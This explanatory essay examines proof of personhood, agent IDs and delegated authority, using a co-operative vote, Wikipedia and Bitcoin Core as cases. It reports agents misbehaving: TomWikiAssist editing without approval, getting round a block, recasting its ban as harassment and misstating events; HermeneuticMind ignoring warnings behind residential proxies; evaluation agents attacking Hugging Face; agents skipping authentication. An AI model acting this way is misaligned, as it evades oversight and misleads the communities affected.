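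Government documents reach the most people. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification, so most of the world's population has some. About 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and British Columbia already issues something similar. human.tech's *Proof of Personhood Explained* describes how a zero-knowledge proof can then confirm to a website that someone has a valid document without showing it the document. But someone with two nationalities may have two passports. Many websites check documents by asking for a photograph of the user holding one, and AI tools can now fake such pictures. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

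People can vouch for one another without relying on a government. BrightID relies on people who confirm that they know one another, while Proof of Humanity combines vouching with a video of the applicant's face. Both are vulnerable to the collusion that Douceur described among the people who vouch. Software can look for signs of collusion, such as a group of 50 accounts that vouch for one another when only two outside members vouch for any of them. According to human.tech, this analysis has trouble detecting small, careful attacks, and a vouching network is hard to start where no community exists. By Adler and colleagues' count, Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

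Gatherings rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. In a "pseudonym party", people meet at an announced time, the organisers close the doors, and everyone inside receives one token on the way out. Nobody has to give a name. If several towns take part, they must meet at the same time, or someone could attend one party and drive to the next. The residents could do this at their annual meeting. On a larger scale, each group has to trust that organisers elsewhere aren't handing out tokens to people who never came.

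The project Idena moved the idea online by having everyone solve puzzles during the same short period, so that one person would not have time to solve them for several accounts. It had several thousand members in April 2022. But its method has the same weakness as the CAPTCHA, because an agent that can solve the puzzles can run many accounts at once. Meeting in person avoids this but excludes night-shift workers, carers and anyone who lives far away.

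### World's case for scanning eyes

The largest system built specifically to prove personhood is World, formerly Worldcoin, which uses iris scans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, summarizes its views in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). World believes that AI will create great wealth but may destroy many jobs and make people hard to tell from bots, so humanity needs both a proof of personhood and a basic income.

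To get a World ID, a person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their irises. TACEO's *MPC for iris code uniqueness* explains that the system compares the scan with those of everyone already registered. This comparison happens only at sign-up, and afterward the user relies on zero-knowledge proofs like those described above.

World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026) describes government IDs as ineffective and a surveillance risk. Face recognition on a phone doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the face matches the phone's owner, so somebody with ten phones could pass on all ten. World argues that without a check for uniqueness, AI agents could hire "human farms", offices like call centres where workers supply a human presence around the clock.

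A central database of faces would catch some duplicates, but World considers faces too easy to fake and too imprecise. Imprecision becomes a bigger problem as the number of users grows. Suppose a system confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. Since it compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, a database of 18 million people would produce about 18 false matches per newcomer, and almost nobody could join. Worldcoin's white paper *World ID implementing PoP at scale* therefore concludes that the iris is the best basis for checking uniqueness worldwide.

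In April 2026, World claimed nearly 18 million verified people in 160 countries. Proof of Talk describes this as the company's own, unaudited figure. It is about three times the 6 million World announced in July 2024, but only about 0.2 per cent of the world's population. When World counted 16 million users, a promotional article in BeInCrypto reported over 1,500 Orbs in 23 countries, so people elsewhere presumably had to travel to one. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. The company hopes to attract more through links with services such as Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign.

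Governments have objected to how World collects data. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reported that Kenya had suspended the platform and several other countries were investigating it. Critics accused the company of in effect bribing people to hand over sensitive data. Adler and colleagues add that some governments restricted data collection, saying it broke local law, and that some of those restrictions were later lifted. Proof of Talk compares three kinds of system and finds that only biometric ones have drawn sustained enforcement. These actions concern consent and data handling, so they are not evidence that the iris check fails to catch duplicates.

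The privacy objections go beyond legal ones. Forrester's *The Web Needs A Way Of Proving That You’re A Real Person* criticizes the Orb's hardware and software for being proprietary, which means users have to take the company's word for what the device does. It also points out that World promises in its white paper to delete images by default, so it could still keep them when the user consents. World has since said that it is releasing the protocol behind World ID as open source, but that alone would not let a user verify what a particular Orb does with a scan. A leak would be serious because people cannot replace their irises as they would a password.

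World replies that proof of personhood protects against surveillance, since websites have less reason to monitor users who have been verified as unique people. This is plausible if every website would otherwise require a passport, but less convincing for a forum that currently asks for no proof of identity.

World also denies that its system centralises power. It argues that online influence already belongs to whoever can afford bots and purchased accounts, and that limiting each human to one identity spreads it more widely. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* disagrees and describes the project as showing "a desire to rule the world". Altman has an obvious conflict of interest because he also runs OpenAI, whose agents make such proofs necessary. Adler and Hitzig were at OpenAI when they proposed personhood credentials, though their paper says it endorses no particular system.

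These two positions are partly about different kinds of power. World may be right that its system would reduce the influence of people who run bots, even if the issuer also gained power over who counts as a person. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist and vote with them, and because the proofs are anonymous, nobody could pick out the false ballots afterwards. The co-operative would at least notice if its secretary had issued 1,250 credentials to 1,000 members, but nobody knows the right total for a global issuer. Worldcoin's *Solving PoP at scale*, part of World's white paper, says that no single entity should control the issue of a global credential, yet it also describes the Orb as the one component that everyone has to trust.

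Biometric Update contrasts World's approach with that of Phil Windley, a writer on digital identity who favours state-endorsed identity. He argues that private companies cannot provide a solid public foundation, and that the important questions are who may issue and revoke credentials and what rights people have when the system fails. Citizens can challenge a public body in court or vote out the government behind it. That is a good reason to prefer state-endorsed identity in countries where courts and elections work, but it is little help to dissidents in countries where they don't.

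### Buying and borrowing credentials

Even a perfect check at enrolment does not stop people from selling or lending their credentials later. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential can open unlimited accounts. People would verify themselves, then hand the accounts to AI systems. A similar underground trade in registering accounts already exists, and they cite an estimate that it was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That estimate is very uncertain, and it covers ordinary accounts, which are much easier to produce than personhood credentials.

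Even so, with a limit of one account per credential, the building firm that wants the co-operative's garden can no longer invent 201 members. Since the real members are split 600 to 400 against the sale, the firm would need credentials from 101 of the 600. At an assumed $50 each, these would cost $5,050, which is not much for a firm that expects to make $100,000, but it would have to approach at least 101 neighbours, any of whom might report it.

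Low turnout makes the firm's task easier, because members who don't plan to vote give up little by lending their credentials.

Voting alone in a polling booth offers some protection against vote buying, because the buyer cannot be sure that the voter did as she agreed. If she hands over her credential instead, the buyer can cast the vote himself without having to trust her.

Issuers can make this trade less attractive. Adler and colleagues recommend short expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, so that a buyer would need the seller's help repeatedly. World uses face authentication to hinder the sale and theft of World IDs. But every extra check is a burden, especially for people who are uncomfortable with technology, and no check can stop a willing seller from completing it and then letting the buyer use the credential.

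### Who made the choice?

A person who receives a credential may also hand the account to an agent without being paid. World offers a tool, AgentKit, for lending one's proof to an agent. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could let an AI system run his verified profile on a dating site, but they note that he would have one profile instead of hundreds, which limits the harm.

Their argument holds for fraud that depends on numbers. But in a vote, each member is allowed only one ballot anyway, so the limit does nothing to discourage her from letting an agent fill it in. Every ballot would belong to a different member and the count would be correct, but the co-operative would not know whether the members had chosen for themselves.

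A website that wants to forbid this has few ways to detect it. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. Like the CAPTCHA, this tests behaviour, and agents can learn to imitate human habits. A ballot also provides much less evidence than a social media account, because it may consist of a single click.

Cryptography can tie a ballot to a valid credential. Worldcoin's white paper describes how a user can include a signal in the proof, such as the preferred option in a vote. But the phone will produce the same proof whether its owner or an agent on the phone picked the option. A face scan at the moment of voting would show that the owner was present, but she could still vote as the agent recommended. If 600 members gave the same company's agent access to their credentials, the co-operative would receive 600 valid ballots, each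 from a real person, and the proofs would not show that one system had filled them all in.

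## What identity would an agent need?

Besides checking that its members are people, the housing co-operative could ask agents to register as agents. Its secretary would then have to decide what counts as one agent.

### One model, 50 instances, three operators

Suppose 50 agents apply to join the budget discussion. They all run on the same AI model, a large file of numbers called weights. Each running copy is an instance. One instance works for a resident, nine for a letting agency and 40 for the building firm that wants the garden. The firm's instances share one set of notes and post under 20 names. The agency's instances keep separate notes but post from a single company account.

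| What the secretary counts | Resident | Letting agency | Building firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | shared | shared | shared | 1 |
| Running instances | 1 | 9 | 40 | 50 |
| Separate memories | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Named accounts | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 |
| Operators | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

There could be anywhere from one to 50 agents. Leaving the weights aside, the building firm's share of the agents ranges from 9 per cent if the secretary counts memories to 91 per cent if she counts accounts.

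Counting participants by their model weights would treat the resident's agent and the firm's as one participant, although they work for opposite sides. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus two layers of software, a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, while the scaffold provides tools and memory. Operators can build very different agents around the same model.

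Counting memories or accounts would encourage the firm to make more of them. It could copy its notes into 40 files in a moment, and Moltbook showed how easy it can be to create accounts. Operators are harder to multiply, although a firm can set up subsidiaries, but counting operators means no longer counting the agents themselves.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because they have different instructions, one malfunctions, or an attacker has hijacked one, so anyone tracing harm needs to know which session caused it.

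This definition makes instances easy to create. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and continues both conversations, each branch is a separate instance. If software merges two instances into a new one while the originals keep running, there are three. That is harmless in a log of incidents, but if each instance had a vote in an election, an operator could create new voters at will.

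### What an agent ID records

An agent ID is a record attached to an instance of an AI system. Chan and colleagues propose that it contain an identifier, which is a unique string naming the system and the particular instance, and attributes, which can be any information that might help someone dealing with the agent. They tentatively suggest including a document that describes the system, a database of incidents involving it, and links to the instances that this one came from or created. They would add the user's identity only where a lot is at stake.

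The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, issues the ID when a user starts a new session. A session that the user saves and reopens keeps its ID. A branch of a session gets a new ID with a link to the session it came from.

When an agent presents an ID to the co-operative's budget website, the website needs to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to this agent and not to one that copied it. Existing technology can do much of this. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, a digital signature shows who issued the ID, and standards for labelling digital content can tie an ID to a particular output. The co-operative must also trust the issuer, and cryptography cannot show whether the issuer is trustworthy.

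A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the system. Certificates can even mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Research cited in the paper found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

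IDs are most useful after something has gone wrong. In a scenario from the 2024 paper, a user's agent creates sub-agents on several companies' systems to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from these IDs back to the original agent, and its deployer can find the user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might be able to find the user without IDs by tracing internet addresses, in which case IDs would only save time.

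An agent might also malfunction and flood many websites with messages. Each website can block it, but cannot keep it off the others. If the websites all report the same ID, the deployer can see what is happening, shut the agent down and tell its user.

The later paper distinguishes this record from identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. Such a link would have helped in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic, so the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

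### Giving an agent a limited permission

Knowing where an agent comes from does not show that anyone has allowed it to vote. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that permission. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. For example, people can already use these standards to let a calendar service read their airline bookings.

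The member who will be abroad during the vote could use the method as follows:

1. He logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about him.
2. He registers his agent with the provider, and an agent token describes the software.
3. He signs a delegation token, which refers to both of the others and sets out what the agent may do. It might permit one ballot in the garden vote before Friday and nothing else.
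4. The agent presents the tokens to the budget website, which checks them with the provider. The website then knows that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what he has permitted.

Ordinary software should carry out these checks. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents were supposed to authenticate one another but occasionally agreed to skip the step.

The permission must also be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. If the member writes "vote as I would, but leave anything controversial to me", the agent may misjudge what he finds controversial. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard. They suggest having an AI system translate the instructions into exact rules about what the agent can access, which the user then reviews. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests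 start granting them without reading them.

A delegation token can expire at a set time and can include an address where the website checks whether the member has cancelled it. If he cancels it on Thursday, the website will reject a ballot that his agent submits on Friday. But cancelling the token does not undo a vote the agent has already cast. For that, the voting system would have to let members replace an earlier ballot.

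The chain can start with a personhood credential, which lets the website verify that one human is behind each delegate and reject a second delegate from the same person. This largely solves the counting problem for AI delegates, because the organisers count principals, whether one instance or 40 worked on a ballot.

Current practice falls short of this. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that there is a single step from one service to another, but an agent may act much later and through several services. Unmodified, OAuth pushes developers to either let the agent reuse the user's login token or give it a permanent key with broad powers. If the absent member's agent reused his token, the budget website would treat the agent as the member himself.

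### Systems on trial

In March 2026, World worked with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase to launch a trial version of AgentKit, its tool for lending a World ID to an agent. The agent then carries proof that a unique human is behind it, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. AgentKit also works with x402, a system for small payments by agents, so flooding a website would cost money.

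World argues that websites need such proof because a few people on Moltbook used large numbers of agents to promote particular cryptocurrency tokens and distort measures of engagement. If that happened, Moltbook suffered the kind of manipulation that Wiz's figures showed was possible. But World has an interest in the claim because it offers such proof.

AgentKit proves that the human behind an agent is unique. It does not prove that the agent is unique, since one person can delegate to several agents, and it does not establish which model an agent uses.

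ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, mainly so that people and agents can find one another. It has registries for identity, reputation and validation. Xia and colleagues rate its verifiability as low because it relies on statements made outside the blockchain, with no on-chain proof that they are correct. A related proposal, ERC-8126, adds cryptographic proofs and a risk score from 0 to 100, but does not stop one operator from registering many agents. When Xia and colleagues reviewed 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI or agents, only two were final, and ERC-8004 was still a draft.

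Other proposals build on ordinary web logins. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the model, its provider, the particular instance, the user who delegated the task and the purpose. It also lists permissions, such as reading and drafting emails, and is valid for 24 hours.

That sample covers a single step from a user to an agent. If the agent passes work to sub-agents, a website needs to check every link in the chain back to the user. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format can carry such a chain in a form that can be verified. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft in this area, AIMS, was still at an early stage in April 2026.

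| System | Does it show the agent's origin? | Does it show authority? | Does it show uniqueness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Yes, if the issuer is reliable | Not by itself | Only of the instance |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | Yes | Only of the principal, with a personhood credential |
| AgentKit | It shows a human backer, not the software | It shows that someone lent a World ID, not for which choices | Only of the human |
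| ERC-8004 | As far as the outside statements are true | No | No |
| OIDC-A | Yes | Yes | Only of the instance |

### Why registered agents cannot yet be counted as voters

None of these systems shows that two registered agents should count as two voters. Xia and colleagues state a formal requirement for agent identity. For any agents *a*₁ and *a*₂ with identifiers *id*₁ and *id*₂:

*a*₁ ≠ *a*₂ ⇒ *id*₁ ≠ *id*₂

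Different agents must have different identifiers so that a registry doesn't confuse them. A vote also requires that different identifiers belong to different voters, because otherwise one operator can collect hundreds of valid IDs. Applying this second requirement depends on deciding what counts as one voter, since a firm's 40 instances are distinct from one another but could be counted as 40 voters or as one.

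Xia and colleagues list agent identity as an open problem. Proof of personhood uses a person's body or relationships with other people to establish that they are unique. Agents have no bodies, and copying their capabilities costs almost nothing. Xia and colleagues mention deposits, attestations by operators and model fingerprints as possible substitutes.

Deposits make each identity more expensive. Suppose the co-operative gives every registered agent a vote in return for a $100 deposit, which it refunds unless the agent turns out to be a duplicate. The building firm needs 201 extra votes to force the sale of the garden, so it has to deposit $20,100. If it gets everything back after a month, it loses only about $84 in interest, at 5 per cent a year.

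The deposit therefore deters the firm only through the threat of losing it, which works only if the co-operative can detect duplicates. If the co-operative catches one in ten, the firm loses about $2,000, compared with the $100,000 it expects to make. At that detection rate, the deposit would have to be about $5,000 per agent to cancel out the profit. Few residents could afford that for an agent of their own, so a deposit high enough to stop the firm would also keep most of them out.

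With operator attestation, the firm signs a statement that all 40 agents belong to it, and the co-operative counts them as one. A dishonest firm could leave some out or register them through subsidiaries. An AI company could confirm how many instances each customer runs, but only on its own systems. Attestation is stronger if every operator must present a personhood credential or an entry in a company register. But the co-operative would then be counting people and companies rather than agents, so an agent admitted as a member in its own right would have no vote separate from its operator's.

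A model fingerprint is a characteristic pattern in a model's weights or output that can reveal which model someone is using. It would identify all 50 agents as the same model, so it would not distinguish the resident's agent from the firm's. Counting voters by fingerprint can also produce too many, because an operator can change a model slightly by training it further, and Chan and colleagues would give each altered version a new system identifier.

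Cryptography can go further and prove that a particular model produced a particular output. Xia and colleagues report that the leading method takes just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. They consider this far too slow for interactive use, though it could be fast enough for voting. The proof would show which model made each choice, but not whether 50 ballots came from 50 separate participants.

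Attestation tied to a verified person or company looks the most promising of these substitutes because it doesn't depend on spotting duplicate agents. It suits AI delegates well, but none of the substitutes yet provides a basis for equal votes for agents that would vote in their own right.

### The case against compulsory IDs

A group might still require agent IDs for accountability. Chan and colleagues themselves advise against a universal requirement. They recommend limited experiments where agents can have a large effect, such as when they make large payments or contact people.

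Privacy is one reason for caution. Even if an ID doesn't name the user, the times and details of her agent's activities may be enough to identify her. A deployer's database linking IDs to customers could leak, or a government could demand it. An assistant that keeps the same ID for a long time could reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Chan and colleagues worry that political actors could then target such assistants to influence how their users vote. The 2025 paper adds that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers, such as a resident who wants to use an agent to report that the secretary has misused the fund.

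In reply, Chan and colleagues stress that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the link. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only under certain conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This would protect the resident from her neighbours, but not from a careless or pressured intermediary. A secret ballot needs stronger protection, so the website could check that a delegate has permission to vote and then record the vote under a pseudonym like those that personhood credentials provide.

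Compulsory IDs could also give too much power to the companies that issue them. People who run agents on their own computers might have to switch to a company's service or stay out. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues security certificates to websites. But an operator could use such a service to get thousands of IDs, which would make the IDs useless for counting votes, though they could still help websites recognise an agent that has caused trouble before. Websites could also let agents without IDs take part at a slower rate. This would work for a discussion but not for a ballot, where an agent only needs to submit once.

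A dishonest operator can leave out an agent's ID and have the agent fill in the same form as a human visitor, or borrow someone else's ID. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring an ID from any visitor who fails a test like a CAPTCHA, but newer models already solve many of those puzzles.

The co-operative could close this gap by requiring every participant to present either an agent ID or a personhood credential. All 1,000 members would then have to prove they are human to keep out a few undeclared agents, and an agent with a borrowed credential would still get through. A group that doesn't want to impose this on its members has to look for undeclared agents by examining what participants write and how they behave.

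## How do Wikipedia, open-source projects and public consultations tell agents from people?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and listed eight features typical of the lasting ones. Agents make two of these features especially hard to maintain: clear limits on who may use the resource, and a chance for most people affected by the rules to help change them.

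In the Swiss village of Törbel, only citizens could use the communal summer pasture, and each could send only as many cows there as he could feed through the winter. Cheating was hard because the villagers all knew one another and could count the cows.

Wikipedia and open-source software projects are also commons institutions, bodies whose members jointly maintain a shared resource and make its rules. But almost anyone can edit an article or propose a change to a program, usually under an invented name. The projects can be this open because reading an article doesn't use it up. However, the volunteers who check strangers' contributions have limited time. If an agent needs a minute to write an article and an editor needs an hour to check it, an agent that runs all day creates 1,440 hours of checking, enough to fill an eight-hour day for 180 editors.

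Agents also complicate rule-making. In the villages Ostrom studied, the people who made the rules suffered if the rules were bad. An agent doesn't depend on the encyclopedia it edits, and its operator may not care about the encyclopedia. If everyone who edits can help make the rules, agents could help decide how many agents to admit.

Ostrom found that long-lasting commons tended to start with mild penalties and increase them for repeat offenders. Such penalties work on people who want to keep their place in the community, but less well on operators who can replace a blocked account.

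### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has allowed automated editing since 2002, when a program turned American census data into short articles about towns. As of May 2024, its bot policy makes a person responsible for each bot. The operator gives the bot a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and identifies their own account on the bot's page. The operator must also repair any damage the bot does.

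The bot's operator also needs approval for each task before the bot starts work. The Bot Approvals Group, a panel of community-approved volunteers, looks for evidence that other editors want the task done and usually monitors the bot during a short trial. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience of similar work. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval.

On Wikipedia, an operator cannot use a bot to take part in discussions as a second person, because the bot's account counts as the operator's alternative account. The operator should not use it to reply to messages about the bot either. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, so nobody can use a bot to gain authority the community has not given them.

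Wikipedia's bot policy gives bots little room for judgement. In general, unsupervised bots may not correct spelling, because only context shows whether an odd spelling is a mistake. Editors make exceptions for some tasks, such as undoing vandalism, if they have agreed on a tolerable error rate. These rules suit programs that repeat one narrow task at high speed, normally up to twenty edits a minute, but an agent can work at a human pace and choose a different task each time.

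Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by discussion. The editor who closes a long debate is supposed to weigh the arguments, much as an IETF chair does, rather than count supporters. Editors may not use several accounts to make a position look more popular than it is, but some do, and Wikipedians call these accounts sock puppets. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that people working for Jeffrey Epstein created networks of sock puppets to sneak changes past administrators.

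### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, its article on Long Bets was good enough to pass a casual review. But the volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

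The account soon replied that it was an agent. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It also posted a notice on its user page disclosing this and accepting responsibility for the accuracy of its edits. The notice could not replace a responsible operator, since Wikipedia had no way to hold the agent to its promise.

ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, an editor known on the site as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account because the rules prohibit unregistered bots. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), the agent later wrote on its own blog that it had not applied for approval and that the block was fair.

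A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page, the page where other editors leave messages. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on that page what the agent's purpose was. The agent answered at length and volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. Editors twice tried to stop the agent from replying with a technical countermeasure, but the countermeasure worked only the first time.

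The agent then posted a formal complaint on the page. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and alleged that an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur, and interfered with its participation. It also described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. Because the block prevented it from filing the complaint on the proper noticeboard, it asked any uninvolved editor to file it there. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to the talk page as well.

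The complaint relied on rules that protect contributors, although nobody had accepted the agent as a contributor. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the same rules apply to bot accounts as to any others, but the operator deals with other editors. A complaint about the agent's treatment should therefore have come from him.

It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Gizmodo, citing 404 Media, identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs said he set the agent to work because important subjects were missing from Wikipedia. According to the agent's blog, he told it to edit, but it chose the articles and made changes without asking him. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a post in which the agent objected to questions about whether it was "real enough" to have made those choices. But Jacobs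 said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, so the posts are weak evidence that the agent had a grievance of its own.

The agent's account of events is also unreliable. It claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian puts its first edits and the flag in the same week. Its blog left out the complaint against the editors.

Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to have an identifiable operator, but Wikipedia also strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity. An operator can follow both rules by giving a Wikipedia account instead of a real name. TomWikiAssist offered a real name but no responsible account, and the editors had no reliable way to check the name. The software had either exposed its operator or named an innocent person who might have been blamed.

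On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It also used residential proxies, which make traffic harder to trace by routing it through home internet connections. It stopped when editors challenged it, and an administrator blocked it.

Lebleu told reporters that editors had been lucky with TomWikiAssist because it operated openly, whereas other agents have a reason to hide if disclosure leads to a ban. Under the bot policy, honest operators can instead apply for permission, but only for the narrow tasks that editors are willing to approve.

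### From banning new articles to banning AI text

Before these cases, Wikipedia had adopted a guideline that prohibited using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline did not cover additions to existing articles. Willison (2025) dates the guideline's adoption to 24 November 2025.

On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a ban on using these models "to generate or rewrite article content". Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the new rule. The rule allows two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia.

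*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (Maiberg) gives the result as 40 to 2. This fits with *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), which describes a discussion among more than 40 editors. Even if the count was not decisive in itself, it shows how far opinion had moved since 2023, when the community considered a ban too harsh.

The 40 to 2 tally also shows how few people decided, since AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* puts the community at millions of editors. *Templates and sovereignty*, a study of five language editions, argues that relatively few users created many of Wikipedia's most important rules and presented their decisions as community consensus. Ostrom's condition still holds in the sense that other editors could have joined in. But 39 undeclared agents on the other side would have made the tally 40 to 41,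 and the outcome would then have depended on whether the person closing the discussion noticed that their arguments were weak.

The March rule concerns text, so it applies both to agents and to people who paste from a chatbot. An agent also needs approval as a bot, and it may not write article content. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that English Wikipedia also prohibits generative AI in talk-page discussions, so agents cannot legitimately take part in debates about the site's rules. Other language editions set their own rules. The Spanish edition has already banned using these models to create or expand articles, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*.

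In June 2026, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that AI was not trustworthy enough to edit articles directly. He thought agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Editors would still decide whether the news belongs in an article.

### The limits of detection

A ban on AI text requires some way to recognise it, and even a very accurate detector will often flag people by mistake when agents are rare. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to agents, and its detector catches 99 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of people. It will flag 99 agents and 99 of the 9,900 people, so a flagged account is as likely to belong to a person as to an agent.

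The result depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to agents before anyone runs the detector:

| Agents among 10,000 accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

A detector's flags are more likely to be correct where AI text is common. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped to create about 5 per cent of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. At that rate, 84 per cent of the articles flagged by this imaginary detector would have been created with AI help.

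Repeated checks create more false alarms, so the most active members would be falsely accused most often. If each comment by a human member has an independent 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, someone who posts 100 comments has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

Real detectors are less dependable than this one. Tech Newsday reports that AI text detection is still unreliable, and that Wikipedia acknowledges in its policy that some people's writing resembles AI output. Operators can also run their agents' text through a public detector and revise it until it passes.

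False accusations of AI use can drive away the volunteers the rules are meant to protect. A participant in the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* describes an editor who put invisible text in a message to catch an accused author using AI to reply, but this revealed no AI use. The participant also mentions reports that several people left the German Wikipedia after what they considered unfair accusations. This is a critic's account, and it does not show how common such cases are.

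Wikipedia's editors partly look for carelessness instead of AI authorship. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a rule that lets them delete a new page without discussion if it contains faults that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as references to works that do not exist or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user. Few careful writers would make these mistakes, so the rule should produce few false accusations, but it catches only careless users of AI.

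Since 24 September 2026, one of English Wikipedia's editing tools has warned users who paste text that still contains a chatbot's metadata. An operator can avoid the warning by removing the metadata first.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of edits by someone who has repeatedly added AI text, without reviewing each one. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Whoever removes them should link to a discussion that justifies the removal and invite any editor to restore the material, provided that editor makes it comply with the rules and takes responsibility for it. The restored text can stay even if nobody finds out who or what wrote it.

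Rules on conduct and responsibility are easier to apply fairly than rules that depend on knowing who wrote something. An editor can check whether a source supports a sentence without knowing who wrote it, and a person under suspicion can defend herself by showing the source. This approach doesn't work for ballots, because a vote has no references to check.

### Open-source projects and the cost of review

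In an open-source project, a stranger can usually propose a change to the code (a pull request), and experienced contributors review it before it becomes part of the program. In *doc*, the developer willcl-ark (2026) proposed adding an AI policy to the documentation of Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network. The proposal dates from May 2026, and the project had not adopted it by 22 June.

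Under the draft, AI is welcome as a coding tool, but contributors should submit AI-written code only if they know the programming language, could have written the code themselves and understand how it affects the rest of the program. They must explain the change in their own words and may not answer reviewers' questions by pasting a chatbot's replies. They must label any AI output they quote.

It also prohibits autonomous agents from contributing. When others found this ambiguous, willcl-ark explained that he did not object to developers using agents in their own work. He wanted to stop agents from finding a task, doing it and submitting the result without a person involved, because they could find endless "useful" work. A person should choose the task, understand the change and be responsible for it.

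Another contributor, kanzure, opposed the policy, arguing that people who submit low-quality AI code will not read it. A reviewer, mzumsande, replied that well-meaning newcomers would. Many of them cannot program well but may believe that AI now lets them help, and their submissions take up scarce reviewing time on software where security is critical. The reply persuaded willcl-ark to make the wording stricter, although he still saw the policy mainly as something for moderators to cite when rejecting a contribution.

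Others doubted that the project should single out AI. One long-standing developer, ajtowns, argued that contributors should understand their changes whatever tools they use, and that a document about fast-changing tools would soon need revision. He had already posted AI-written comments that he thought were an improvement. Another participant complained that the debate had used up review time.

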